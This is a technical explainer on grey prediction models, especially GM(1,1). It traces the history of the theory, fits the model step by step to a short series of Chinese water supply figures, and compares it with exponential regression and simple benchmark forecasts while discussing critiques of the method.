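# Grey prediction models for very short annual series: how they work and how far to trust them

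## The problem of very short annual series, and the grey approach to it

Grey prediction models forecast short series of numbers, usually yearly totals, from as few as four observations. They belong to grey system theory, which the Chinese control engineer Deng Julong founded in 1982. Chinese planners adopted the theory during the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it in engineering, energy, hydrology, medicine and many other fields. The basic model, GM(1,1), fits a simple growth equation to the running total of a series, then takes differences to get back to yearly values.

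### Five figures and a request for three more

Suppose that at the start of 2016 a water planner has five yearly figures, and a ministry wants forecasts for the next three years. Wei and Xie (2020), in *On unified framework for continuous-time grey models*, give a real series of this kind for China's "other water supply", which comes from treated waste water, collected rain, desalinated seawater and similar sources. The values from 2011 to 2015 were 44.80, 44.60, 49.94, 57.46 and 64.50. Wei and Xie print the unit as billions of cubic metres, which is probably a slip for hundreds of millions, the customary unit in Chinese water statistics. Percentage errors are the same in either unit. The last year whose value the planner may use, here 2015, is the forecast origin.

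Five years of monthly data would give the planner sixty values, including five Januaries to compare with one another. Five yearly values have no seasonal pattern, only a trend, and they do little to determine its shape. A straight line through them misses the values by 3.9% on average, and a curve that grows by a constant percentage each year misses them by 3.4%. That difference is too small to choose between the two, yet by 2018 the line reaches 78.4 and the curve 84.5. A planner who expected growth to slow would forecast a lower value than either.

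The same series also shows how badly the recent past can mislead. From 2006 to 2010 the values were 22.70, 25.70, 28.74, 31.16 and 33.12, and the last two yearly gains were smaller than the two before. Those figures reasonably suggested that the supply was levelling off, but it jumped by 35% in 2011.

A more flexible method makes forecasts worse on data this short. A polynomial with five coefficients passes exactly through all five values from 2011 to 2015. Extended forward, it gives 69.1 for 2016, 70.0 for 2017 and 66.6 for 2018, a decline, while the actual supply rose to 86.4. Because the polynomial has as many adjustable constants as there are observations, it reproduces the random fluctuations in the data along with any trend, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

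Wei and Xie had the same problem with machine-learning methods, even though they used twelve years of data (2004 to 2015) instead of five. Their small neural network forecast each year from the two years before it, through three hidden units. Such a network has thirteen adjustable weights, but twelve values with two lags leave only ten to train on. Its average error was 2.9% on the training years and 11.2% on the next three. The error of support vector regression, another flexible machine-learning method, rose from 6.1% to 33.3%, and it forecast an immediate fall in a series that was rising steeply. Wei and Xie suggest overfitting as the likely reason, and say they had already simplified both methods to avoid it. This is one series with three test years, so it can't rank the methods in general, but thirteen weights are too many to fit to ten values from any series.

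### Fit, forecast and the simplest rivals

Most of the methods above use least squares to set their constants. The least-squares line or curve is the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps between it and the observed values. Because the gaps are squared, one large miss adds more to the sum than several small ones.

A curve's fit is how closely it follows the values used to choose it, and its forecast accuracy is how closely it matches later values. The polynomial shows how much the two can differ. To measure forecast accuracy, a forecaster sets aside the latest observations, called the holdout, fits the model to the earlier ones and uses the holdout only to score the forecasts. In the water example, the holdout is 2016 to 2018, when the supply was 70.85, 81.20 and 86.40.

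The usual score in the grey literature is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For r holdout years with actual values x and forecasts x̂,

MAPE = (100 / r) × Σ |x̂ − x| / x

so a MAPE of 5 means that the forecasts missed by 5% of the actual value on average, in either direction. The same formula applied to the fitted years gives a MAPE of fit. A reader of grey papers should always check which of the two an author is quoting.

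A MAPE means little without something to compare it with, and two very cheap forecasts serve as the standard. The naive forecast repeats the last value for every future year. The drift forecast draws a straight line from the first value to the last and extends it. With n values, the drift forecast h years ahead is

x(n) + h × [x(n) − x(1)] / (n − 1)

For the five water figures, the yearly step is (64.50 − 44.80) / 4 = 4.925. Neither forecast requires fitting, so a more complex method is worth using only if it beats them on the holdout.

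| Forecast made from 2011–2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Holdout MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual supply | 70.85 | 81.20 | 86.40 | |
| Naive | 64.50 | 64.50 | 64.50 | 18.3% |
| Drift | 69.43 | 74.35 | 79.28 | 6.2% |
| Least-squares straight line | 67.94 | 73.16 | 78.39 | 7.8% |
| Constant percentage growth | 69.43 | 76.60 | 84.51 | 3.3% |
| Five-coefficient polynomial | 69.10 | 70.00 | 66.64 | 13.0% |

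Drift, which uses only the first and last values, beats the straight line that uses all five. Wei and Xie used a standard program to choose an ARIMA model (a common statistical family that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors), and its forecasts of 68.80, 73.10 and 77.40 are exactly the drift forecasts from the twelve-year series. Constant percentage growth does best in the table because the supply kept growing at a roughly constant rate, which the planner could not have known in 2016.

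Constant percentage growth is exponential, meaning that each year's increase is proportional to the amount already there. Few real quantities keep it up for long. In logistic growth, the increase also depends on the room left below a ceiling, called the saturation level, so the curve flattens as it approaches that level. The early part of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential one, and a forecaster with only five figures from that stretch usually can't tell which curve they came from. Grey modellers use GM(1,1) for exponential growth and the grey Verhulst model for growth that slows towards a ceiling.

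### Deng Julong and the meaning of "grey"

Deng (1933–2013) came to forecasting from control engineering. According to Liu, Yang and Forrest's *Grey Systems Analysis* (2022), he took a degree in electrical machinery at the Huazhong Institute of Technology, joined its staff in 1955, and became known in the 1960s for a method of controlling systems with many variables. He later worked on fuzzy mathematics, which deals with categories without sharp boundaries. In the late 1970s he turned to predicting and controlling economic systems, where he had only some of the information he needed.

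His founding paper, *Control problems of grey systems* (1982), appeared in *Systems & Control Letters*. According to Domenteanu, Crișan and colleagues in *Exploring Grey Systems in Uncertain Environments* (2025), the 1982 paper set out the ideas of a grey system and a grey matrix, along with results on stability and controllability, which are control engineering topics. The forecasting models came slightly later, and Wei and Xie date them to 1984.

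The colour is a play on the engineer's "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody can inspect. An investigator knows nothing about a black system, everything about a white system, and something in between about a grey one. Most economies and river basins are grey in this sense. Engineers already had the term "grey box" for a partly understood device, but Wang and Huang (1987) report in *The Comparative Study on System Dynamics and Grey System Theory* that Deng thought a box suggested something sealed off from the outside, and that he wanted the analyst to use whatever was known about the inside as well.

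The forecasting model GM(1,1) uses only a handful of past values. A planner who knows that three desalination plants will open next year cannot include that information. Wang and Huang, who worked in the rival school of system dynamics, made a similar complaint in 1987, that grey models reproduced a system's behaviour but left out its structure. They thought grey methods gave good short-term forecasts and system dynamics was better suited to the long term, but they gave no figures for either judgement. In forecasting, "grey" describes the forecaster's lack of data and knowledge better than it describes the mathematics, which is mostly ordinary least squares.

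### The claim for accumulation

The distinctive step is accumulation, which replaces a series with its running total. Grey authors call this the accumulating generation operation, or AGO. For the water figures from 2011 to 2015, the running totals are 44.80, 89.40, 139.34, 196.80 and 261.30. The small dip in 2012 no longer shows, and the totals rise in a smooth, steepening curve.

For proponents this smoothness is the key to the method. Xie (2022), in *A summary of grey forecasting models*, names accumulation as the main difference between grey models and all others, and holds that it helps to uncover the law of a system's development from limited data. The underlying assumption, as Wei and Xie report it, is that many systems store and release something like energy, and that they do so according to an exponential law. Yearly values may look erratic because disturbances hide the law. Adding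 the values up is supposed to bring it out, and the modeller can then describe the running total y with a differential equation, that is, an equation relating the speed at which a quantity changes to its size:

dy/dt + ay = b

This equation has only two constants, a and b, to estimate from the data. Each value after the first supplies one equation for estimating them. Three observations would therefore give two equations, which the two constants would fit perfectly whatever the data were. Four observations, the minimum that Wei and Xie state, give three equations, one more than is needed to calculate the constants. That one spare equation may not be enough to support a forecast.

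Part of the smoothness comes from the summing itself. The running total of any positive series rises every year, even when the yearly values fall, and each total includes all the earlier ones. So a smooth curve of totals doesn't by itself show that the original series follows an exponential law.

### Uptake

Liu (2022), in *Development of Grey System Theory and Its Wide Application in Natural Science*, explains that in the 1980s local governments all over China were drawing up agricultural zoning and economic development plans, just as economic reform and changes to the statistical system were breaking the continuity between old and new data. Planners who needed forecasts had only short series to work with, and grey system theory was promoted for exactly that situation. Deng himself led the planning studies for Yi County in Hebei and the city of Laohekou in Hubei.

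The field developed institutions quickly. *Memorabilia of the establishment and development of grey system theory* (Liu, 2022) lists a first national conference in 1984, Deng's first book in 1985, university courses in 1986 and an English-language journal edited by Deng in 1989. Sifeng Liu, who wrote this timeline and had been Deng's doctoral student, set up an institute for grey systems in Nanjing in 2000, which became the centre of the field. National societies in Poland, Pakistan and Turkey date from 2017 to 2019.

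The Chinese literature on grey systems is very large. Liu searched CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, for ten grey-system terms and found 230,874 items from 1982 to 2020. The yearly number passed 10,000 in 2008 and was close to 16,000 in 2020. Nearly half of the items are master's or doctoral theses. The ten terms also cover grey methods for ranking, clustering and decision-making, so forecasting papers are only part of the total, and the search doesn't show how large a part. The English-language literature is much smaller. Domenteanu and colleagues counted 9,169 documents in the Web of Science database up to September 2024, with a peak of 649 in 2022 and 563 in 2023. The two journals that published the most specialise in grey systems. These counts are not evidence of accuracy, because a method that needs only four numbers and a spreadsheet would be popular with thesis writers whether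 or not it forecast well.

### The dispute

Critics and supporters disagree about whether accumulation achieves anything. Gu (2016), in *Analysis of GM grey model and theory*, argues that accumulating the data complicates a simple matter, and that a simpler model can replace the grey one. Another Chinese critique, *Research on the Some Problem of the Grey Forecasting*, tries to prove that the forecasting model is theoretically incomplete and maintains that academics have misunderstood it. Some researchers who work with grey models want to repair them. Evans (2014), in *An alternative approach to estimating the parameters of a generalised Grey Verhulst model*, keeps the growth curve but changes the method of estimating it. Wei and Xie, who work in the field, concede that nobody had clearly explained the mathematics of accumulation before, and recommend a reformulation that models the original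 series directly. Supporters point to the theory's record of applications and its youth. *Emergence and development of grey systems theory* grants that it still has "immature and imperfect parts", as any young theory would. Liu believes the theory survived the doubts because of practical demand, but his own list of unresolved problems, forty years after Deng's paper, includes the standards for choosing and testing a grey forecasting model.

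## How to fit GM(1,1), step by step

Fitting GM(1,1) takes five steps: compute running totals of the series, average neighbouring totals, run a straight-line regression, solve the differential equation, and take differences to return to yearly values. A spreadsheet is enough, and with five observations you can do the calculation by hand. The example is again China's "other water supply" from 2011 to 2015, with 2015 as the forecast origin.

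In the formulas, x(k) is the value for year k, counting 2011 as year 1, and n is the number of observations, here five. The running total is y(k) and the background value is z(k). A hat, as in x̂ or ŷ, marks a number from the fitted model. The tables show rounded numbers, but the calculation uses full precision, so some sums and differences may look wrong in the last digit.

Wei and Xie give the unit as billions of cubic metres, which makes their figures ten times too large. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *全国水环境情况(2000-2014年)* (2016), an official table of national water statistics, lists "other" supply for 2011 to 2014 as 44.8, 44.6, 49.9 and 57.5, in units of 100 million cubic metres. The 2014 figure is therefore 5.75 billion cubic metres, a little under 1% of China's total supply of 609 billion that year. The choice of unit changes b but not a.

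### Adding up and averaging

The first step replaces the yearly values with running totals:

y(k) = x(1) + x(2) + … + x(k)

This step assumes non-negative values at equal intervals. For a series with a missing year, Wei and Xie multiply each value by the number of years since the previous observation before adding it to the running total. The water series has no gaps.

The model describes how these totals grow, through the equation dy/dt + ay = b. When a is negative, the total rises by a fixed amount b per year plus a further amount proportional to the total already reached. Nobody can observe dy/dt, the speed of growth at a single instant. Over a whole year, though, the total rises by exactly that year's value, x(k). Adding up both sides of the equation over year k therefore gives

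x(k) + a × (average level of y during year k) = b

*Improved GM(1,1) model based on Simpson formula and its applications* (2019) gets the same x(k) on the left by a rougher method, which treats one year as a short enough step for the yearly change to approximate the derivative.

The average level of y during the year is still unknown, since the planner has the total only at the start and the end. The second step estimates it by the midpoint of those two totals, which is the background value:

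z(k) = [y(k−1) + y(k)] / 2, for k = 2, …, n

This is the trapezoid rule, which replaces the curve of the running total with a straight line from one year-end to the next. Since the true curve bends upwards, the line lies slightly above it and the average comes out slightly too high. The error is small on the curve fitted below, where the average level during 2015 is 228.0 and the midpoint of the two year-end values is 228.7.

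Evans gives a less formal reason for averaging. He points out that once the yearly change has replaced the derivative, it isn't clear whether y in the equation should be the total at the start of the year or at the end, so the model uses a weighted average of the two. For the water series, regressing on the plain average gives growth of 13.3% a year, while year-end totals alone would give 12.4% and opening totals alone 14.2%. The averaged version is the one in general use. Comert, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Grey Models for Short-Term Queue Length Predictions for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, list it as the "basic form" of GM(1,1) and the year-end version as the "original form".

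| Year | k | Value x(k) | Running total y(k) | Background value z(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | 44.80 | 44.80 | |
| 2012 | 2 | 44.60 | 89.40 | 67.10 |
| 2013 | 3 | 49.94 | 139.34 | 114.37 |
| 2014 | 4 | 57.46 | 196.80 | 168.07 |
| 2015 | 5 | 64.50 | 261.30 | 229.05 |

The first year, 2011, has no background value because it has no earlier total to average with, so five observations give four pairs of x and z.

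### Estimating a and b

With z(k) in place of the unknown average, the equation becomes x(k) + a z(k) = b, or

x(k) = b − a z(k)

This is a straight line, with the background value on the horizontal axis and the yearly value on the vertical one. Its intercept is the grey input b, and its slope is −a, the development coefficient with its sign reversed. The third step fits the line by ordinary least squares. Writing x̄ and z̄ for the averages of the four x values and the four z values,

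−a = Σ (z − z̄)(x − x̄) / Σ (z − z̄)²

b = x̄ + a z̄

The average x̄ covers 2012 to 2015 only, so it is 216.50 / 4 = 54.125. The average z̄ is 578.59 / 4 = 144.6475.

| Year | z − z̄ | x − x̄ | Product | (z − z̄)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −77.5475 | −9.525 | 738.64 | 6,013.61 |
| 2013 | −30.2775 | −4.185 | 126.71 | 916.73 |
| 2014 | 23.4225 | 3.335 | 78.11 | 548.61 |
| 2015 | 84.4025 | 10.375 | 875.68 | 7,123.78 |
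| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1,819.14 | 14,602.74 |

The slope is 1,819.14 / 14,602.74 = 0.124575, so

a = −0.124575

b = 54.125 − 0.124575 × 144.6475 = 36.1055

Grey papers usually write this step in matrix form, as (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀY, which gives the same result. Y is the column of yearly values from the second year on, and B has the background values with a minus sign in its first column and ones in its second. A spreadsheet's built-in slope and intercept functions also work, but the slope function returns −a, so its sign has to be reversed to get a.

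The line gives 44.46, 50.35, 57.04 and 64.64 for the four years, all within 0.42 of the observed values. Wei and Xie attribute such residuals to noise in the data and the error of the trapezoid rule. The regression minimises the sum of squared residuals in the yearly values, and uses the running totals only as the regressor.

### Solving the equation from the first value

The fourth step turns the two constants into a curve. Rearranging dy/dt + ay = b gives

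dy/dt = −a (y − b/a)

The quantity in brackets, y − b/a, changes at the same speed as y because b/a is constant. It therefore grows exponentially at the rate −a. For the water series, b/a is 36.1055 / (−0.124575) = −289.83, so in the model the running total plus 289.83 grows exponentially.

An exponential curve also needs a starting point. The standard choice makes the curve pass through the first observation, so that ŷ(1) = x(1). The solution, which grey authors call the time response function, is then

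ŷ(k+1) = [x(1) − b/a] e^(−ak) + b/a

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The exponent contains k and the left-hand side k+1 because the clock starts at zero in the first year. With the water figures the bracket is 44.80 + 289.83 = 334.63, and so

ŷ(k+1) = 334.63 × e^(0.124575k) − 289.83

Setting k = 0 returns 44.80, as it should. Setting k = 5 gives the total up to 2016, which is 334.63 × 1.86428 − 289.83 = 334.01. (The near match between 334.63 and 334.01 is a coincidence.)

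The first observation appears in the formula but has no influence on any forecast, so a GM(1,1) model fitted to five values forecasts from only four of them. Wei and Xie prove that adding a constant to the first value changes b but leaves a and every later fitted value unchanged. This is because the constant raises all the running totals equally, which shifts the regression line sideways without changing its slope. If the 2011 figure were 0 instead of 44.80, b would be 41.69, but the bracket x(1) − b/a would still equal 334.63.

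### Back to yearly values

The curve forecasts running totals, and the ministry asked for yearly supply. The last step takes the difference between neighbouring points on the curve:

x̂(k+1) = ŷ(k+1) − ŷ(k)

For 2016 this is 334.01 − 260.94 = 73.07.

| Year | k in the formula | e^(−ak) | Fitted total ŷ | Yearly value x̂ | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0 | 1.00000 | 44.80 | 44.80 | 44.80 |
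| 2012 | 1 | 1.13267 | 89.19 | 44.39 | 44.60 |
| 2013 | 2 | 1.28294 | 139.48 | 50.28 | 49.94 |
| 2014 | 3 | 1.45314 | 196.43 | 56.95 | 57.46 |
| 2015 | 4 | 1.64592 | 260.94 | 64.51 | 64.50 |
| 2016 | 5 | 1.86428 | 334.01 | 73.07 | |
| 2017 | 6 | 2.11161 | 416.78 | 82.76 | |
| 2018 | 7 | 2.39176 | 510.52 | 93.74 | |

The planner's forecasts are therefore 73.1, 82.8 and 93.7, or 7.3, 8.3 and 9.4 billion cubic metres. All three were too high, with the largest error in 2018.

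The fitted values for 2012 to 2015 differ from those on the regression line by at most 0.13, which is less than most of the fitting errors. For 2015, the line gives 64.64 and the curve gives 64.51. They differ because the regression equation relates whole years and the differential equation relates instants, so nobody can derive the second exactly from the first. *Grey Power Models Based on Optimization of Initial Condition and Model Parameters* (2012) reports that Deng acknowledged this mismatch. He called the differential equation and its solution approximate replacements.

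### The forecast is a constant percentage increase

Substituting the solution into the last step, as Comert and colleagues do, gives the yearly forecast in a single formula:

x̂(k+1) = (1 − e^a) [x(1) − b/a] e^(−ak)

Only the final factor depends on k. Going forward one year multiplies it by e^(−a), and therefore

x̂(k+1) / x̂(k) = e^(−a)

For the water series, e^0.124575 is 1.1327, so from 2013 on every fitted or forecast value is 13.3% above the one before. The running total doesn't grow by a fixed percentage because it includes the constant b/a, but that constant drops out when the planner takes differences. The fitted GM(1,1) model therefore reduces to a starting level and a growth rate. The constant-percentage curve in the earlier table has the same form, but it grew by only 10.3% a year because that fit included the 2011 value.

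The forecast changes by the same percentage every year. A supply that grows by 13.3% a year doubles about every five and a half years. Extended to 2050, the fitted curve reaches 5,049, over four-fifths of the water China supplied from all sources in 2014. When a is positive, the percentage is negative, and the forecasts shrink towards zero without reaching it. When a is exactly zero, b/a is undefined, and the forecast is b for every year.

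The yearly growth rate is e^(−a) − 1, which −a only approximates. Here −a is 0.1246, so the rate is about 13.3%, not 12.5%. The difference comes from compounding within the year and widens as growth gets faster.

### Slips that spoil a calculation

Signs cause the most trouble, because grey authors don't agree on how to write the equation. The same fit to the water data yields three different-looking pairs of constants:

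| Equation for the running total | Used by | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| dy/dt + ay = b | Comert and colleagues | −0.1246 | 36.11 |
| dy/dt = ay + b | Wei and Xie | 0.1246 | 36.11 |
| dy/dt = a + by | Evans | 36.11 | 0.1246 |

Each convention works with its own solution formula, but the forecasts go wrong if someone estimates the constants from one paper and uses the formula from another. If the planner put Wei and Xie's a = 0.1246 into the time response function above, the model would give 28.7 for 2012, fall by 11.7% a year and forecast 17.4 for 2016. An error that large is easy to notice, but a misread published coefficient is harder to catch because the name varies too. For example, *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Grey Models* (2021) uses the equation in the table's first row but calls −a the "development coefficient". A reported development coefficient of 0.12 may therefore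 mean growth or decline, and the reader has to look at the equation to find out which.

Another mistake is to stop at the fourth step and report the running total, which would put the supply for 2016 at 334.0, five times the 2015 value. A less obvious mistake is to subtract an observed total from a fitted one, when both must come from the fitted curve. Subtracting the actual total up to 2015, 261.30, from the fitted total up to 2016 gives 72.71 instead of 73.07. The result looks reasonable, but it mixes the model's forecast for 2016 with its accumulated error up to 2015.

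Off-by-one-year errors in the index are the hardest to see, and some appear in published papers. *A comparative study of statistical and machine learning models on near-real-time daily emissions prediction* (2023) defines the background value as the average of the current and next running totals, but pairs it with the current value instead of the next one. Applied to the water series, this formula pairs the 2011 value with the average of the 2011 and 2012 totals, and so on up to 2014. The estimated growth drops from 13.3% to 8.5%, and the forecast for 2016 is 59.3, below what China had already supplied in 2015. The 2015 value enters the regression only through that year's running total, because pairing it with an average would require a total for 2016.

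The time index can also be off by one in the solution. Evans sets time to zero in the first year, so observation n + H falls at time n + H − 1, but his printed forecast formula uses n + H in the exponent. Taken literally, the formula gives 82.8 for 2016, which is the correct GM(1,1) forecast for 2017. Comert and colleagues' formula for the background value has a misprint that could also cause errors. It has z on both sides, but the right-hand side should contain running totals.

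Rounding too early is a more ordinary mistake. The constant a appears in an exponent and also divides b, so its later digits affect the forecast. Rounding a to −0.12 while keeping b at 36.11 lowers the 2018 forecast from 93.7 to 90.6.

The best way to catch mistakes is to run the finished formula over the observed years before using it to forecast. The first fitted total should equal the first observed value exactly, and each fitted yearly value should be close to the observed one. Evans's formula fails this check, giving 73.1 for 2015 against an observed 64.50. The formula fitted with wrongly paired background values also fails, giving 54.7 for the same year.

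## What accumulation does, and how GM(1,1) relates to exponential regression

A fitted GM(1,1) model describes a series by a starting level and a growth rate. Exponential regression, an ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the series, estimates the same two quantities without running totals or a differential equation. Critics of grey models therefore ask what the extra steps add.

Evans describes grey prediction as fitting a trend, usually a curved one, and extending it into the future, and he considers the differential equation an unnecessary complication. He instead fits a curve directly to the running total. For GM(1,1) that curve is a constant plus an exponential, such as 334.63 × e^(0.124575k) − 289.83 for the water series. Evans guesses the constant, subtracts it from the running total, fits a straight line to the logarithms of what is left, and tries other guesses until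 the line fits best.

Gu, a harsher critic, considers the differential equation theory unsuitable and thinks the method's individual successes are luck and don't show that it works in general. Complaints about the mathematics go back at least to 1994, when Ceng Jijin's *Research on the Some Problem of the Grey Forecasting* appeared in Wuhan University's geomatics journal.

### The same forecasts from logarithms

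GM(1,1) and exponential regression give almost the same growth rate for the water series. The natural logarithms of the values for 2012 to 2015 are 3.798, 3.911, 4.051 and 4.167, and the least-squares line through them rises by 0.1247 a year. GM(1,1) gave 0.1246, and both amount to growth of 13.3% a year.

| Year | Observed | GM(1,1) | Exponential regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 44.60 | 44.39 | 44.46 |
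| 2013 | 49.94 | 50.28 | 50.36 |
| 2014 | 57.46 | 56.95 | 57.05 |
| 2015 | 64.50 | 64.51 | 64.63 |
| 2016 | 70.85 | 73.07 | 73.21 |
| 2017 | 81.20 | 82.76 | 82.93 |
| 2018 | 86.40 | 93.74 | 93.95 |

The GM(1,1) and exponential regression forecasts never differ by more than 0.21, but both methods miss the actual 2018 supply by more than 7. The holdout MAPE is 4.5% for GM(1,1) and 4.7% for the regression, a difference far too small to favour either.

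Wei and Xie prove why the two methods agree so closely. If y is the running total, then dy/dt, the speed at which it grows, is the rate of supply at that moment, x. The grey equation dy/dt + ay = b therefore becomes

x + ay = b

Now take the rate of change of each term. The constant b drops out, and the rate of change of y is x again, which leaves

dx/dt = −ax

This is the equation of a pure exponential. Conversely, integrating dx/dt = −ax, with x starting at b minus a times the opening total, gives back the grey equation. So b has no effect on how fast the series grows and only helps to set its starting level. Wei and Xie call b a redundant degree of freedom.

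For the water series, the starting rate is 36.11 + 0.1246 × 44.80 = 41.69. The supply rate is then 41.69 × e^(0.1246t), where t is the number of years since the end of 2011. That rate averages 44.39 over 2012, which is the fitted value in the table.

The proof shows that both methods fit the same kind of curve, but they may give different growth rates on noisy data because they weight errors differently. Exponential regression minimises squared errors in the logarithms, which are roughly percentage errors, while GM(1,1) minimises squared errors in the yearly values. On a short series with little scatter, this difference hardly matters.

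Wei and Xie also fitted dx/dt = −ax directly to the twelve years from 2004 to 2015. Their forecasts for 2016 to 2018 were 71.90, 80.61 and 90.38, with an average error of 2.3%. But they warned that the curve rises too fast for medium- or long-term use.

### The unused first observation

The regression in the table leaves out 2011 because the first value has no influence on a GM(1,1) forecast. If the planner mistyped 44.80 as 448, the forecast for 2016 would still be 73.07.

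The mistake would also be hard to spot, because the fitted curve passes through the first value whatever that value is. The error for the first year is therefore always zero, and counting it makes the fit look better. The MAPE of fit is 0.51% over 2012 to 2015, but including 2011 lowers it to 0.41%.

Tien showed in *A new grey prediction model FGM(1, 1)* (2009) that the fitted values and forecasts don't depend on the first entry. Wu, Liu and colleagues proved the same result in *Properties of the GM(1,1) with fractional order accumulation* (2015), calling it a shortcoming and attributing it to ordinary accumulation. Wu, Jiang and Li (2019) also found it in the discrete grey model, which doesn't use the differential equation.

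To fix this, Wu, Jiang and Li put an arbitrary number in front of the series, so that the first real value becomes the second entry and affects the fit like the others. Doing this to the water series before fitting GM(1,1) cuts the estimated growth from 13.3% to 10.8% a year, because supply barely changed between 2011 and 2012. The 2016 forecast falls to 70.3 and the 2018 forecast to 86.3, both very close to the actual values. That accuracy was partly luck, since an unusually low value in 2011 would have raised the forecasts instead, but the change shows how much one observation in five can matter.

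Only three of the minimum four observations are usable. Wu, Jiang and Li say their model can forecast from three observations, which is the same number of usable values.

### A built-in underestimate of growth

GM(1,1) gets the growth rate slightly wrong even when the data contain no noise at all. Suppose each yearly value is exactly e^r times the one before, so that r is the true growth rate. The running total then has the form

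y(k) = P e^(rk) + Q

where P and Q are constants. The yearly value is the difference between two neighbouring totals, and the background value is their average:

x(k) = P e^(rk) × (1 − e^(−r))

z(k) = P e^(rk) × (1 + e^(−r)) / 2 + Q

Dividing x(k) by z(k) − Q cancels P e^(rk) and leaves

x(k) / [z(k) − Q] = 2 (1 − e^(−r)) / (1 + e^(−r)) = 2 tanh(r/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard spreadsheet function. The ratio is the same every year, so the points lie exactly on a straight line with slope 2 tanh(r/2). Least squares finds that line, so the model's estimate is −a = 2 tanh(r/2) instead of r, which is too low for any growing series.

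| True rate r | True yearly growth | Estimate, −a | Yearly growth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.52% | 0.0999 | 10.51% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.4898 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 171.8% | 0.9242 | 152.0% |

The error comes from the trapezoid rule, which makes the background values slightly too high, so a smaller slope is enough to match the yearly values. For modest rates the shortfall is about r³/12, so doubling the growth rate makes it eight times as large. At the water series' rate it is 0.00016, too small to matter. For very fast growth the estimate, 2 tanh(r/2), levels off just below 2. The model also understates the speed of an exponential decline.

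Zhou and Li (2015), in *The Optimizing Whitening Differential Equation of GM(1,1) Based Non-Homogenous Exponential Series*, give an extreme example. Their series is the powers of e from e^1 (2.718) to e^7 (1,096.6), so r is exactly 1. They fitted GM(1,1) to the first six values and forecast the seventh. The fitted values grow by a factor of 2.52 at each step, which is e^0.924, matching the formula.

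Zhou and Li report a forecast of 1,673.4 for the seventh value, which is 52.6% too high. A model that underestimates growth shouldn't overshoot, and the cause is an indexing error. The reported figure is 2.52² times the fitted sixth value, which makes it the forecast for the eighth. The correct forecast for the seventh value is 664, which is 39% too low, so GM(1,1) does fail on this series, but by underestimating. Several variants of the model, including Zhou and Li's own, largely or wholly remove this bias.

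### Why running totals look smooth

Summing alone can make even a shuffled series look smooth. With the five water figures shuffled into the order 57.46, 44.60, 64.50, 44.80, 49.94, a straight line against time accounts for only 7% of the variation in the yearly values. It accounts for 99.7% of the variation in their running totals, which are 57.46, 102.06, 166.56, 211.36 and 261.30.

The totals look smooth because they grow faster than the errors in them. If the yearly errors are independent and of similar size, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of years, while the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of years. With typical errors of 10% in each yearly value, the five-year total is off by about 4.5%, although the absolute error is larger than in any single year.

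The planner needs next year's supply, though, which is the difference between two successive totals. Differencing the observed totals gives back the original figures with all their errors. Lin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Study on mechanism and filter efficacy of AGO/IAGO in the frequency domain*, treat accumulation and differencing as filters. For example, a disturbance that alternates between +1 and −1 adds 1, 0, 1, 0 to the totals, which is half the original swing, and differencing restores the full swing. GM(1,1) avoids this by differencing its fitted curve instead of the observed totals, but any method that fits an exponential gives smooth forecasts.

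Accumulation also links the errors. If the figure for 2012 is too high, so is every total from 2012 onwards. When the yearly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the four-year and five-year totals have a correlation of 0.89. Five totals close to a smooth curve are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent measurements equally close to one.

This weakens Evans's case for his own method. He expects fitting the totals to give more reliable estimates because the totals vary less than the yearly values, and he supports this with the usual regression statistics, which assume independent errors. His general point that GM(1,1) amounts to fitting a trend doesn't depend on those statistics.

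The standard GM(1,1) regression has yearly values on the left-hand side, so it avoids some of this problem, but it has another. The background value can be written as

z(k) = y(k−1) + x(k)/2

Half of each yearly value is therefore also on the right-hand side, so an unusually high year raises both sides. Ordinary least squares works best when the errors are unrelated to the regressor. *An Optimized Fractional Grey Prediction Model for Carbon Dioxide Emissions Forecasting* acknowledges that the regression may break the conditions of the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which least squares is the most precise method of its kind. Wei and Xie also concede that measurement error biases the estimates and that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

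Cui (2007), in *Statistical-Grey Consistent Grey Differential Equation Modelling*, a master's thesis in statistics, criticises grey modellers for keeping the coefficients from a regression but ignoring the information about their precision. They will even forecast from a coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The slope for the water series is 0.1246, with a standard error of 0.0036 by the ordinary formula, so it is distinguishable from zero by that measure. But the formula ignores the overlap between x and z, and the standard error is based on only four points.

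Ill-conditioning is a minor objection to accumulation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2001) warned that accumulation makes the least-squares equations badly ill-conditioned, so that small changes in the inputs can cause large changes in the solution. The condition number, the usual measure of this sensitivity, is about 165,000 for the water figures. Measuring the supply in tens of billions of cubic metres, instead of hundreds of millions, reduces it to 31 and changes only the unit of the forecasts. *Adjust Measurement Unit Algorithm for Ill-posed Problem of GM(1,1) Model* proves that such a change never affects the relative errors. A spreadsheet carries about fifteen digits, which is enough for either version, but heavy rounding in a hand calculation may cause trouble.

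### Integral matching

A better argument for accumulation than the one about hidden laws is that it avoids estimating rates of change from differences between noisy values. Suppose an analyst believes that a series follows dx/dt = −ax and wants to estimate a. The obvious method, gradient matching, estimates the rate of change from the data and compares it with the level. But the yearly changes in the water supply from 2012 to 2015 were −0.20, 5.34, 7.52 and 7.04. Each is a small difference between two larger numbers and contains the errors of both.

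Integral matching avoids differencing by integrating the equation first:

x(t) = x(start) − a × (area under x from the start to t)

The analyst now needs the area under the curve instead of its rate of change, and some of the errors cancel when the area is added up. By the trapezoid rule, the areas from 2011 to each of the next four years are 44.70, 91.97, 145.67 and 206.65. Regressing the yearly values on these areas gives a slope of 0.124575, which is exactly the GM(1,1) estimate.

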